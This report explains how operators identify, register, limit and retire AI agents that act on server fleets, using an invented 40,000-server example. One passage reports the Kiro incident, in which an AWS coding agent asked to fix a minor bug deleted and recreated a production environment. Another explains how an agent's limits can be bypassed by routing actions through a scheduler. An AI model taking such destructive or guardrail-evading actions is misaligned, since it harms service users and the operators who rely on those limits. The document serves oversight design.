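# Agent registries, autonomy levels and fleet-impact scope in fleet operations

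## Agents, the fleets they act on, and how their actions are identified

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. It does this by calling tools, which are other programs that read data or change something. Companies that run very large numbers of computers now let agents investigate faults in those machines and, in some cases, repair them. As teams build more agents, an organisation can lose track of which ones it has, who is responsible for each and how much each could change.

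An agent registry is an organisation's authoritative record of its agents. An autonomy level grades how much an agent does without a new human decision. Fleet-impact scope has no standard definition, but here it means the largest part of a fleet of machines that an agent could change before something outside the agent stops it. An organisation can use the level and the scope together to work out who has to approve an action, what limits apply and who can stop the agent. To do this, it must first be able to tell its agents' actions apart from those of its staff and its other software.

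### Agents, fleets and control planes

In Google's Prodcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, the engineer Swapnil Haria explains agents by starting from an ordinary algorithm, whose steps a person can follow with pen and paper. If a language model replaces one step, that step becomes unpredictable, but the script around it stays. His example is a doorbell camera that plays a sound when the model recognises the postman. A full agent has no script. It takes an input, picks a step, reads the result and picks the next one, and nobody can trace beforehand how it will reach its answer.

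What such a program can do depends on its tools. Many tools only fetch information, such as measurements, logs or the list of recent software releases. Others make changes, such as starting the rollout of a new software version. Haria's colleague Ramón Medrano Llamas adds that operators need to know what they are handing over, because it is not trivial to predict when and how an agent will call a given tool.

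A fleet is a large set of similar machines that an organisation runs as one system. Google uses the word for its own servers, and its *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* puts the company's computing power at over 1,000 times what it was twenty years earlier. (Site reliability engineering, or SRE, is Google's name for the work of keeping large services running.) Agents can form a fleet too. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an emergency control that revokes agents' permissions "across the fleet", which could mean the machines or the agents. Here, "fleet" alone means the machines, and "agent fleet" means the set of agents an organisation runs. The sizes of the two have little to do with each other, since a single agent can act on many thousands of machines.

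An agent reaches the machines through the control plane, the software that receives requests to change a fleet, checks them and carries them out. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes a time before Google had one, when engineers logged in to a "master" machine to do their administration. They could reboot every search machine at once, for example, using a file that listed what each server was for and a tool that sent one command to many servers. Borg, the cluster manager that came later, treats a collection of machines as a single pool and takes requests through a central coordinator. When requests pass through a central point like this, the operator can check them there and record who made them.

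An invented operator will serve as the running example. It has 40,000 servers in 4 regions, and each region has 5 cells of 2,000 servers. A cell is a group of servers that the operator can take out of service together without stopping the rest. The operator runs four agents:

- Agent A summarises alerts for the engineers on call.
- Agent B restarts failed servers.
- Agent C drains traffic from a cell.
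- Agent D changes a configuration value in all regions.

Agent B is a borderline case. If it restarts every server that fails a health check, it is ordinary automation, even if its makers market it as an agent. It counts as an agent only if a model reads the logs and decides whether to restart the server or try something else first.

Agent C drains the cell by removing its entry from the load balancer, the software that spreads incoming requests over the cells, so that traffic goes elsewhere. Papapanagiotou and colleagues observe that a drain might carry little risk on a normal day and a lot during a regional peak. In the example, if the region's other four cells share the drained cell's traffic equally, each takes on a quarter more work, so a region already running above 80 per cent of its capacity cannot absorb all the extra traffic.

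### Why operators use agents, and how far an error travels

When an alert goes off at Google, the engineer on call typically needs three or four minutes to get to a desk, according to Haria, and then faces thousands of lines of logs per minute, or sometimes per second. By then, an agent can have checked whether a new release went out and whether it produces more errors than the old one. Medrano Llamas says this saves the first five or ten minutes, which an engineer would otherwise spend finding out what is going on. This matters because the service is often broken for users in the meantime.

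There is also a staffing argument. Programmers with AI assistants write more code, which means more changes to running systems and more things that can break. In its white paper, Google mentions targets of up to four times the output and does not expect human reviewers or manual operations to keep pace. Meta's teams already use AI to debug graphics processor failures and fix outages, according to the abstract of a talk on giving agents access to the company's systems (Meta, 2026).

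Google compared incidents with and without an AI-written hypothesis about the cause, and found that the hypothesis cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10 per cent. For automatically generated investigation dashboards, the white paper reports a cut of roughly 44 per cent on the incidents they support. Both figures are Google's own, and both concern tools that inform a person who then decides what to do, so they apply mainly to agent A rather than B, C or D. The paper reports that agents that change machines themselves have handled thousands of incidents, but it gives no comparable reduction in mitigation time.

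Not every job needs an agent. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion article to the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser state the principle that Google need not replace processes that conventional software already automates well. Long before Google had agents, thousands of its machines went into repair every day without any effort from SRE staff. By that standard, the invented operator should probably ask whether agent B needs a model.

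Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that a failure by an AI agent can have a far larger blast radius (the systems affected by one action or one failure) than a human operator's, and can spread far more quickly. They name no incident in support, but there have been several in ordinary automation without AI.

- Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, tell of a Google engineer who tried to send one rack of machines to have its disks erased. The machines belonged to the content delivery network, which keeps copies of content close to users. A bug in the query selected every machine in that network. Users got slow responses, and the cleanup took two days of manual work.
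- Google's chapter on automation has a similar story about a storage cluster holding several petabytes. An automated process treated an unused first disk as proof that a machine was empty. Engineers had left that disk unused on purpose, and the process wiped all the data at once. Live copies elsewhere saved the dataset.
- Willison (2025) quotes Google's own report on an outage of 12 June 2025. Someone inserted a policy change with blank fields into a database, the database copied it around the world within seconds, and a service that checks quotas crashed in region after region.

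In each of these cases, software did everywhere at once what a person working by hand would have done one machine at a time. An engineer at the invented operator who restarted servers manually, one a minute, would need over 33 hours to get through a single cell, and a colleague would very likely notice before the engineer finished. A control plane can accept one request that covers the whole cell, or all 40,000 servers.

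The speed comes from the underlying automation, and a person with the same tools can do the same harm, as the engineer with the rack did. Agents still add risk because they remove a chance to catch the mistake early.

[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is a drafting slip in the first person. It should read: "Agents do add a risk of their own, because they remove a chance to catch the mistake early."]

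A colleague can review a script before anyone runs it, and might have found the faulty query, but an agent assembles its steps during the incident, so there is no finished text to review. It may also act before the engineer reaches the desk. In the extreme case Medrano Llamas gives, an agent that decides to drain every cluster at once will do so.

### An identity of the agent's own

After an error like that, investigators first need to establish who or what sent the request. A person or program proves its identity with a credential, which can be a password, a key, a certificate or a token (a short piece of signed data). The credential only identifies the holder, and the permissions that the organisation attaches to that identity determine what the holder may do.

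If an engineer asks agent C to drain a cell, agent C first needs a credential that nobody else uses. *Meta's Journey to Safely Unleash Agents at Scale* (Meta, 2026) describes giving each agent unique credentials, and Google's white paper likewise requires agents to have identities distinct from those of human users. Programs have long had credentials through service accounts, but several programs may share one account, and its keys may stay valid for a long time. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a stricter arrangement for customers' agents. Each agent gets a certificate that is valid for 24 hours and renews automatically, and its access tokens work only with that certificate, so a stolen token is of little use.

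The system also has to stop other programs from claiming to be agent C. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) explains how Uber does this. The process running the agent first proves its own identity with a signed document. A central token service then checks Uber's agent registry and issues a token only if the agent is allowed to run in that process. No other service may issue tokens for agents. Each token lasts minutes and works for one destination, so a token for reaching another agent cannot be used to access a database.

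At Meta, each request carries a cryptographically signed token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. The signature lets the receiving system detect any tampering with those identities. At Uber, one agent often passes work to another, so the token lists the whole chain, such as the engineer, the on-call agent she spoke to and the investigation agent it called. The gateway in front of Uber's internal systems can then apply rules to both the person and the agent. The invented operator could use such a rule to let agent C drain a cell only for an engineer who could have drained it herself. The extra checks add little delay. Mathew and colleagues report that 99 per cent of token exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds, with thousands of internal agents on the system.

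Finally, the control plane writes the action to a log. In Meta's example, an agent resizes a production job, and the log should record that an agent, not a human, started the change. Meta distinguishes between people, agents and automation without AI in its logs. It adds agent identifiers to Scuba, where it keeps most of its structured logs, and uses Canopy, a tracing system, to follow an agent's work across several services. Google requires a complete record that nobody can alter, from which authorised staff can reconstruct what a given agent did.

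Recording automated changes is not new. Google's *Repairing network hardware at scale with SRE principles* (2018) mentions a logging service that already captured changes both from tools that engineers started by hand and from tools that ran end to end without them. Labelling agents separately is useful for two reasons. First, it helps investigators know where to look for the cause of a fault. A faulty script repeats the same fault until someone corrects the code, whereas an agent's mistake may come from its instructions, the model or something it read while working. Second, an operator can enforce a rule that applies only to agents, such as Google's rule reserving certain actions for humans, only if the control plane can recognise which requests come from agents.

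There is no finished common standard for any of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a conference session due in November, reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments. Google Cloud and Uber both build on SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying programs, which suggests some convergence in the lower layers.

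### How identity gets lost

An agent's actions are easiest to misattribute when the agent has no identity of its own. If an engineer starts an agent in her own terminal and it uses her credentials, the control plane receives requests that look exactly like hers. The log then records her as the actor, and the agent has every permission she has. Papapanagiotou and colleagues forbid this at Google, arguing that a single errant prompt could otherwise bring down serving infrastructure worldwide.

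SC Media's trade-press commentary *Why AI agents need their own identity* describes a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, an Amazon Web Services coding agent, had a minor bug to fix in a production environment. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, and thirteen hours of downtime followed. Amazon attributed the incident to misconfigured access controls: the agent had inherited the engineer's elevated permissions. A separate identity would have let Amazon narrow the agent's permissions without also restricting the engineer, but it would not have been enough to prevent the incident, since Amazon could have given that identity the same broad permissions.

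Identity can also be lost as a request passes from one agent or system to another. Mathew and colleagues describe an engineer at Uber who asks an on-call agent to deal with an alert. An investigation agent finds that the alert is misconfigured and hands over to a monitoring agent, which proposes a change to the alert's threshold. Before Uber rebuilt its system, the proposal listed the monitoring agent as its source and did not record the engineer. In other cases the receiving system did not record the agent either, only that some service had made a call. Investigators then had to reconstruct what had happened from partial logs in several systems.

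An agent's identity may be "laundered", in Meta's term, when another system acts on the agent's behalf, whether or not this is intentional. For example, agent C may be barred from draining more than one cell but able to file a job with a maintenance scheduler that has no such limit. The scheduler sends the drain requests under its own name, and the control plane applies the scheduler's rules to them. Besides making the log misleading, this bypasses any guardrail (a technical rule, enforced outside the agent, that blocks or limits an action) that depends on recognising the agent. A misconfigured agent that fails to present its own identity bypasses these guardrails too. Meta's answer is to have an adversarial agent look for such bypasses under supervision, and to rehearse recovery on the assumption that some guardrails will fail.

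Identification is also less reliable for older agents. Uber's teams had built several before the token system existed, and the company is still moving existing connections between agents to a standard client that passes the chain of names along automatically. A single agent can also end up with two identifiers. On Google Cloud, an agent that a team deletes and redeploys gets a new identifier, even with the same name, code and configuration. The old permissions remain as inactive entries until someone removes them, and anyone who wants the agent's full history has to know that the two identifiers belong together.

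Some agent actions have no user to name. Meta's agents mostly work from prompts, so each session has a user, but Agent B reacts to server failures without one. Google Cloud distinguishes agents that act on a user's authority from agents that act on their own. For the second kind, the log can name only the agent, so whoever reads it has to look elsewhere for a person to contact.

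## The agent registry: what it lists, how it is filled and how complete it is

An agent registry should list who owns each agent, what it may do and how to stop it. A log entry that names an agent helps an investigator only if she can look up this information. AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer agent registries, but these are partly meant to help developers find agents to reuse, which requires a different list.

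### Catalogues, inventories and registries

A catalogue helps people find an agent to use. An inventory lists every running agent, whether or not anyone approved it. A registry lists the agents that the organisation has approved and the conditions of each approval. Suppose an engineer at the invented operator starts an agent on her workstation to delete old log files. The agent belongs in the inventory as soon as it runs, but in the registry only once the organisation approves it. It may never belong in the catalogue, because no other team needs it.

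AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August 2026 and describes it as a governed catalogue that lets teams find existing agents instead of rebuilding them. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Southwest Airlines executive who values it for the same reason. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, a repost of an AWS article, ordinary users see a "curated, not comprehensive" view that leaves out drafts, rejected records and "shadow" resources. This view suits developers who want a dependable agent, but it omits the agents that investigators are often looking for.

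The other suppliers also mix the purposes. Google Cloud presents its registry both as a hub for "governance and inventory" and as a "unified catalog". Microsoft seems to have shifted from discovery towards inventory. According to the security company Semperis, an early preview of Microsoft's registry used collections of agents to control which agents could find each other. The current documentation, for a product called Agent 365, puts more weight on an inventory of all the organisation's agents, with their owners and risks.

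The word "discovery" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In most product documentation, it means that a developer or an agent finds another agent to work with. For an operator trying to keep control of its agents, it means finding the ones that are running, whether or not anyone registered them. A product that is very good at the first kind of discovery can do little of the second.

One database can serve all of these purposes if every record has a status, such as "found", "approved" or "retired". The operator can then compare what is running with what it has approved, and offer developers only the approved records.

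### What one entry stands for

The operator in the running example has four agents, but that number depends on whether the operator counts designs, deployments or single runs. The deployment is usually the best unit, because it holds a credential and permissions and is what an engineer has to stop in an emergency. Each registry entry should therefore represent one deployment, with one owner, one identity and one set of permissions.

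If the operator deploys agent C twice, each time for two of the four regions and with a separate credential, the registry needs two entries. The code is identical, but each deployment is allowed to drain cells that the other is not. Both entries should identify the shared design, because a fault in one deployment is probably present in the other. Microsoft's preview registry similarly distinguishes a "card manifest", which defines an agent, from an "agent instance", which is one specific deployment of it.

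If the operator instead runs three copies of agent C behind one credential to share the work, one registry entry is enough. Any limit then has to apply to the three copies together, because a limit of one cell per copy would let them drain three of the five cells in a region.

A new model or prompt can change how agent C behaves even when its name, owner and permissions stay the same. It is better for the operator to keep the existing entry, add a version to it and send that version for approval. A new entry for every change would split the agent's history across several entries, and if the operator recorded nothing, the old approval would cover software that nobody had reviewed.

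Operators still have to decide which changes to an agent require new approval. InfoQ reports that in the preview of the AWS registry, updating any record returned it to draft, so teams that often changed their agents faced repeated approvals. For agents that AWS detects automatically, the current rules can require too little review. AWS refreshes a record when the agent's protocol, address or login method changes, and the refreshed version then needs approval. But AWS copies the version number only once, when it first detects the agent. A team could therefore replace agent C's model without triggering a review. An operator could avoid both problems by requiring approval only for changes to the model, prompt, tools or permissions.

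Agent C may also start a sub-agent, a temporary agent that reads the load figures for one region and ends after 40 seconds. If it did this five times for each of 20 drains a day, a registry with an entry for every run would gain 36,500 entries a year, nearly all of them for programs that had already ended. The operator can instead describe the sub-agent once, in agent C's entry, and record individual runs only in the log. A sub-agent needs its own entry if it has wider permissions than agent C or keeps running after agent C has finished. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentHub*, which presents a prototype registry for sharing agents, that agents can install, call or generate other agents. The operator therefore cannot count on a person noticing each new one, and the system that issues credentials has to refuse a sub-agent anything its parent lacks.

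An agent inside bought software is harder to register, because the buyer often cannot see the model or the prompt, and the supplier may change both. The buyer can still see the account the product uses to reach the buyer's machines, and chose that account's permissions. One entry per installation is reasonable, with one of the buyer's employees as owner and the supplier's release number in place of the model and prompt versions. Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* explains that built-in agents, such as those in Google Workspace, enter the customer's registry automatically. The easiest agent to miss is probably one that arrives in an update to a product the organisation already owns, since nobody makes a new purchase.

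The meaning of a total also depends on what the registry counts as one entry. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lists AI "use cases", each an application of AI to a business need, and one use case may contain several models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the IRS later split some entries into several and removed others that turned out not to involve AI. The number of entries can therefore rise or fall while the software stays the same.

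### A sample entry for agent C

The entry below has the fields that the invented operator would need to investigate an action by agent C, approve a change to the agent or stop it.

| Field | Agent C | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 0031, never reused | It stays the same if a redeployment gives the agent a new platform identifier |
| Purpose | Drains traffic from a cell so that engineers can repair it | Reviewers can compare what the agent does with what they approved |
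| Owner | Traffic team, with a named engineer and a deputy | Someone has to answer questions and accept changes |
| Emergency stop | On-call number and the command that withdraws its credential | An engineer from another team can stop the agent at night |
| Identity | Current identifier and all earlier ones | Investigators can match log entries to the agent |
| Location | Platform, account and region where it runs | A scan can match what it finds to this entry |
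| Version | Version 14, with its model, prompt and code | It shows exactly what the reviewers approved |
| Design | Name of the design and its other deployments | A fault here may exist in the others |
| Tools | Reads load figures; removes and restores load balancer entries | Reviewers can tell which tools change something |
| Permissions | Any of the 20 cells | It states the agent's authority |
| Links | The on-call agent may call it; it starts one kind of sub-agent | The operator can trace requests and see what depends on it |
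| Autonomy level | An engineer approves each drain | It shows which decisions still need a person |
| Fleet-impact scope | S2, one cell | It shows how much could go wrong before something stops the agent |
| Basis for the scope | The control plane refuses a second drain while a cell is out | Reviewers can test the claim |
| Approval | Approver, date, version and next review | An approval covers one version for a limited time |
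| Status | Active | Other systems can refuse requests from a suspended or retired agent |
| Last action | Date of its latest request in the log | A long silence may mean that nobody needs it |

S2 is a level on an illustrative scale from S0 (no changes) to S4 (more than one region). Agent C may drain any cell, so its permissions alone would suggest S4. The entry lists it as S2 only because of the rule in the control plane. If someone removed that rule, the entry would be wrong even though the agent had not changed, so the registry needs a separate field for the basis of the scope.

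The registry should store the identifier of agent C's credential but never the credential, because otherwise anyone who could read the registry could act as any agent in it. If the control plane takes its limits from the registry, a person or agent who can change the scope field can grant agent C more power. The owner can propose a new value, but someone else has to approve it, and agent C should have no right to edit its own entry.

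A team can fill in some fields automatically, taking the location, identity and version from the platform and the last action from the log. The purpose, owner, level and scope need human judgement, so these fields are the most likely to be missing or out of date.

### What the available registries record

Many registries draw on an agent's description of itself. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing work between agents, this description is an "agent card", a machine-readable file that the agent publishes at a fixed address on its own host. *Concepts and terminology*, from AWS, explains that an agent record in the AWS registry contains this card. Google's registry often copies an agent's name, description and skills from its card.

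specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields in version 1.0 of the protocol. They cover the agent's name, description, version, connection details, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills. A card may add the provider, the login methods and a digital signature. There is no field for autonomy or for the amount of equipment the agent could change, and the top-level fields of the earlier 0.3 format, which Google Cloud documents, have none either.

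In the sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, "capabilities" records whether the agent can stream its answers and send notifications. A skill can describe draining a cell, but it does not limit how many cells the agent drains.

The suppliers' own fields add some of what the card lacks. Microsoft requires each registration to name either an owner or an application that manages the agent, and has fields for the agent's identity and the blueprint behind it. This format is still in beta, and Microsoft does not support it for production use. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.agentregistry.v1* lists the agent's identity, the framework its developers used and the resource that hosts it, but no owner. AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary*, the short form of an AWS record, has the clearest approval states. A record moves from draft to pending approval, then to approved or rejected.

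| Field | AWS (record summary) | Google Cloud (agent record) | Microsoft (registration) | A2A card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | None | None | Owner or managing application, required | Provider organisation, optional |
| Agent identity | Only in the source details of some automatically detected agents | Yes, when available | Yes | None |
| Version | Yes | Yes, often from the card | Inside the card | Yes |
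| Permissions | None | In separate "bindings" | On the blueprint | None |
| Approval status | Yes | None | None | None |
| Autonomy level | None | None | None | None |
| Fleet-impact scope | None | None | None | None |

The "scopes" field in Google's bindings holds OAuth scopes, which are labels for the kinds of access one program has to another. An OAuth scope might permit an agent to change load balancers without specifying whether it can change one or all of them.

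An operator can usually add the missing fields. The AWS article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted mentions custom fields such as cost centre and data classification, and Microsoft accepts a flexible card. An operator could enter "S2" in either, but the value would only be a note to human readers until the operator connected it to the control plane. Two organisations might also use "S2" differently, so a supplier could not fill in an agent's scope in advance, and the buyer would have to work it out for its own fleet.

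Pautsch and colleagues come closer to what a fleet operator needs by suggesting that an agent should declare its runtime permissions and preconditions in a form that other software can check, much as an Android app declares the permissions it needs. Tools could then flag an agent that requests excessive permissions before anyone adopts it. The operator would still have to calculate how far those permissions reach in its own fleet.

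### Central, company-run and distributed designs

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs, which differ mainly in who keeps the records and who can change them.

The MCP Registry is a central public list of servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A publisher logs in with a GitHub account and, to use a name based on an internet domain, proves control of that domain. The registry stores only descriptions of the servers, and their code is hosted elsewhere. Applications copy the list and answer their users from the copy, which lets a small central service support millions of people. The login and domain checks establish who published an entry, but each company still has to decide whether to give the software access to its own servers.

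Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a company-run registry. The organisation using the agents manages the directory and can tie its entries to access policies. The AWS and Google registries are also company-run. This design suits a fleet operator best because the organisation that approves agent C also controls its credentials and can stop it. Uber's token service, for example, checks the company's registry before issuing an agent a token.

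Distributed designs spread the records over many servers. The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service names each record with a cryptographic digest, a short code calculated from the record's contents. Changing the contents changes the digest, so a reader can detect the change, and any server can hold a copy without coordinating with the others. An index spread over the servers shows where to find agents with a given skill. A2A cards are a simpler distributed arrangement, in which each agent's host serves that agent's card.

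These designs help organisations that do not know each other to exchange agents without trusting one central party. Their weakness for fleet work is in withdrawing agents. Pautsch and colleagues want a revocation to reach every copy of a registry quickly, which is difficult if independent organisations keep the copies. An operator that needs to stop agent C within a minute should not have to wait for those organisations. It can still use signed records, as these designs do, so that nobody can alter an approval unnoticed.

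Company-run registries have a milder version of the same problem. If the token service checks the registry for every request, a registry outage stops agents from getting new tokens, perhaps during an incident. If it uses a stored copy, it may keep issuing tokens to an agent that the operator has just suspended. With a copy up to 5 minutes old and tokens that last 10 minutes, a suspended agent could keep acting for up to 15 minutes. An operator that wants to stop the agent sooner also has to block it at the control plane.

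A company-run registry may also consist of several lists. AWS detects agents separately in each region, so a customer with agents in four regions needs four registries with automatic detection. Google Cloud automatically registers only agents in the project that holds the registry, and teams have to register agents from other projects another way. The organisation has to combine these lists before it can tell how many agents it has.

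### How agents get into the registry

The simplest way to fill the registry is to ask each team to register its agents. Only the team knows what an agent is for and who should own it, so a scan cannot fully replace this step. But a busy team may put it off, and an engineer who regards her agent as an experiment may not think the request applies to her. Registration works better when an agent cannot run without it, as at Uber.

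Platforms can also register agents automatically. Anything a team deploys to Google's Agent Runtime enters the registry by default. On two more general platforms, Google Kubernetes Engine and Cloud Run, a team must first mark its software as an agent. Cloud Run then rejects the deployment if the software lacks an agent identity. This check is useful, but a team can avoid it by leaving out the mark, and Cloud Run then treats the agent as an ordinary program.

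Once an administrator switches detection on, the AWS registry lists all the "runtimes" and "gateways" that the organisation has on AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents. Individual teams do not have to do anything. The first scan can take up to 20 minutes, and later changes are picked up automatically. The scan covers only AgentCore, so it does not find agent B if that agent runs on the operator's own servers or on an ordinary AWS machine.

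Automatic detection can also overcount. AWS labels every runtime as an agent because it cannot distinguish an agent that offers tools through MCP from a plain tool server. An administrator has to correct the label by hand. Google's registry lists agents that do not use A2A but cannot automatically capture their address, identity or skills. An entry without an identity is of little help in an investigation because nobody can match it to the log.

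A scan could also look for agent cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, tried this on 22,341 hosts listed in a catalogue of APIs. 20,185 of the hosts answered, and 65 providers served a card. Fifteen of the 65 still used an address that the protocol abandoned in version 0.3, so a scan of the current address alone would have missed almost a quarter of them. Lane probed public hosts, and companies may publish more cards on their internal networks. Even so, a scan that depends on agents describing themselves will probably miss most of the agents an operator is worried about, since a team that forgot to register an agent has little reason to publish a card for it.

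Credentials and logs offer better evidence, because an agent leaves traces there whether or not its makers describe it. The invented operator could compare its registry each night with the credentials it has issued and with the control plane's log. Each kind of mismatch calls for a different response:

- A credential without an entry may belong to an unregistered agent or to ordinary software. Until someone finds out which, the operator can reduce it to reading only.
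- An entry without a credential needs an explanation. Microsoft calls these "registry-only" agents and notes that they may still be joining the system or may get their identity from another provider. A worse possibility is that the agent is using an engineer's credential.
- A request in the log from an unknown identifier may come from a registered agent that a team has redeployed. This is why agent C's entry keeps the earlier identifiers.
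- An entry and a credential with no activity for months suggest an agent that nobody needs, although an agent for rare emergencies would look the same.

This comparison is strongest for the agents that matter most, those that can change the fleet. An agent needs a credential to make changes through the control plane, and the operator can list every credential with permission to make them. The operator can therefore check each holder of a credential that could restart servers or drain a cell, even if it never finds every agent that summarises alerts.

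The main exception is an agent that runs on an engineer's own credential, because the log shows only the engineer's name. The operator must then look for indirect signs, such as requests sent faster than a person could type, or calls from the engineer's workstation to an AI model. An agent needs a model by definition, so bills and network records for model services can reveal agents that no other list contains, unless the model runs on the workstation itself.

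### Changes of owner and retirement

An owner field goes out of date when the named person changes teams or leaves. Microsoft requires every registration to have an owner or a managing application, but that rule alone does not prevent this. Staff losses can be large. In GAO's audit of the IRS, one research group said it had lost 63 employees who worked full-time or part-time on AI. GAO also suspected that the IRS's counts of retired and paused AI projects were too low, partly because of changes in resources that year.

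The operator can connect the registry to its staff directory, so that when an owner leaves, a task opens for the deputy. The new owner should have to accept the agent explicitly, because she will be answerable for a system she may never have seen. If nobody accepts agent C within, say, 14 days, the operator can reduce its permissions to read-only. This could disable a repair agent just before an outage, so the operator should first warn the teams that depend on the agent.

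Reorganisations can remove an entry altogether. When an account leaves an organisation, AWS deletes all the records that it detected in that account, although the agents there may continue to run. An operator that has sold a business unit still needs to check whether that unit's agents hold credentials for its own fleet, but it can no longer use the automatic records to do so.

Retirement works best in a fixed order. For agent C, the owner would take these steps:

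1. Stop new requests and finish or reverse the current one. If agent C has just drained a cell, someone has to put the cell back into service.
2. Check which other agents and tools call it. Pautsch and colleagues recall the left-pad incident, in which the removal of one trivial software package disrupted thousands of projects.
3. Withdraw the credential and delete the permissions.
4. Watch the log for rejected requests. They show that a copy is still running somewhere.
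5. Shut down the software and mark the entry as retired, with the date and the reason.

Withdrawing the credential before shutting down the software matters because the operator may not know about every copy. A forgotten copy can do little harm without a credential, but it can start draining cells again if its credential is still valid. Deleting the permissions also matters because they can remain after the agent is gone, as on Google Cloud.

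One credential may serve more than one agent. Microsoft keeps credentials on the blueprint, which several agent identities share, and agents made from the blueprint inherit the permissions an administrator grants to it. If both deployments of agent C came from one blueprint, withdrawing the blueprint's credential would stop both, which is useful when the design is faulty. To retire just one, the operator has to disable that deployment's own identity.

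Changing a status in the registry may have no effect on the agent. When an administrator marks an automatically detected record as deprecated, AWS hides the record from searches and stops updating it, but the agent can keep running and even change. A developer browsing the catalogue would conclude that the agent was gone. The status controls the agent only if the token service or control plane reads it.

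A registry should keep an agent's entry after the agent is deleted. An investigator may need to know in March what an agent did in January, but AWS removes the record of an automatically detected agent once a team deletes that agent. AgentHub keeps an append-only log of lifecycle events. It proposes several states (active, deprecated, rotated, retired and revoked), each recorded with a time and a reason. The distinction between retired and revoked is worth keeping because a revoked agent may have caused damage that someone still has to find.

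### What audits have found

Surveys suggest that many companies do not know all their agents, but the figures are hard to use. Forkast, for example, repeats a finding from a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that 92 per cent of security and information chiefs at large enterprises lacked full visibility into the identities of their AI agents. A chief could truthfully give that answer whether the company had missed one agent in a thousand or nearly all of them. Readers cannot tell from the percentage how complete a typical inventory is without knowing the sample, the exact question and the sponsor.

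Government audits are better evidence, because the auditors examined the lists directly and did not sell registries. US law requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI use cases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and some omitted required details such as whether a system was still in planning. Two inventories contained entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

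Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. They also said they had expected some projects to move to a new stage.

The result of five in 20 reflects the quality of the entries agencies submitted, not how many AI uses they left out. An agency could fill in every field for ten systems and still leave out another forty.

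The later IRS audit did look for missing entries, by reading documents and interviewing officials. It found that the inventory omitted several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. It also found that the IRS began work on a system for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. Another 27 use cases were added several months late, and 11 took one to two years or longer. Officials attributed the delays to changes in the requirements and the time it took to communicate them.

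The same audit gives a rough estimate of early coverage. The IRS reported 10 use cases in August 2022. GAO found 43 others that had begun before that month but did not enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later. If all 43 belonged on the first list, it held 10 of at least 53 use cases, or about 19 per cent. The true figure may be higher, since agencies could keep sensitive projects off the public list and the definition of AI changed in the meantime. For example, government guidance required agencies to list all regression models, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

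By June 2025 the IRS inventory had grown to 126 entries, but over a quarter still lacked an explanation of how the agency would benefit. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which included quality checks on the entries.

An empty list can be as hard to interpret as a long one. The Small Business Administration reported no AI uses at the time of the 2023 audit. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, GAO later found that the agency had not published the required inventories from 2021 to 2024. The agency released its first public inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development.

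These audits covered government use cases, many of which were not agents, so their percentages do not transfer directly to a company's agent fleet. A company's task is harder in one respect, because an engineer can start an agent in an afternoon without a budget or a contract. But the company can also search its credentials and logs, which is easier than relying heavily on asking people, as the agencies did.

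### Estimating coverage

An operator can estimate how complete its registry is by comparing it with a second, independent search. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose the registry lists 180 agents, a scan finds 150, and 120 appear in both. Of the agents that the scan found, 120 out of 150 are in the registry, which is 80 per cent. If those 150 are typical of all the operator's agents, the registry holds about 80 per cent of the total. The 180 registered agents are then 80 per cent of some number N:

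N = 180 × 150 / 120 = 225

The two lists together name 210 different agents (180 + 150 − 120). Probably about 15 more are on neither list. Chance alone adds little uncertainty to this estimate with numbers this large. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 5 agents.

The larger danger is that the scan's 150 agents are not typical. The calculation assumes that an agent's chance of being in the registry is unrelated to its chance of turning up in the scan. But a team that uses the standard platform is likely to register its agents, and the scan covers that platform. An agent on an engineer's workstation may be missing from both. Suppose that, in addition to the estimated 225, another 75 agents run on workstations or inside bought software, where both methods miss them. The operator would still count 180 agents in the registry, 150 in the scan and 120 in both, and would still calculate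 that the registry is 80 per cent complete. But it would have 300 agents, and the registry would list only 60 per cent of them.

The estimate fails if the scan also fills the registry, because the registry then contains everything the scan found. The comparison gives 100 per cent however many agents the scan missed. An operator that relies on automatic detection therefore needs to test the result against a different source, such as credentials or bills for model use.

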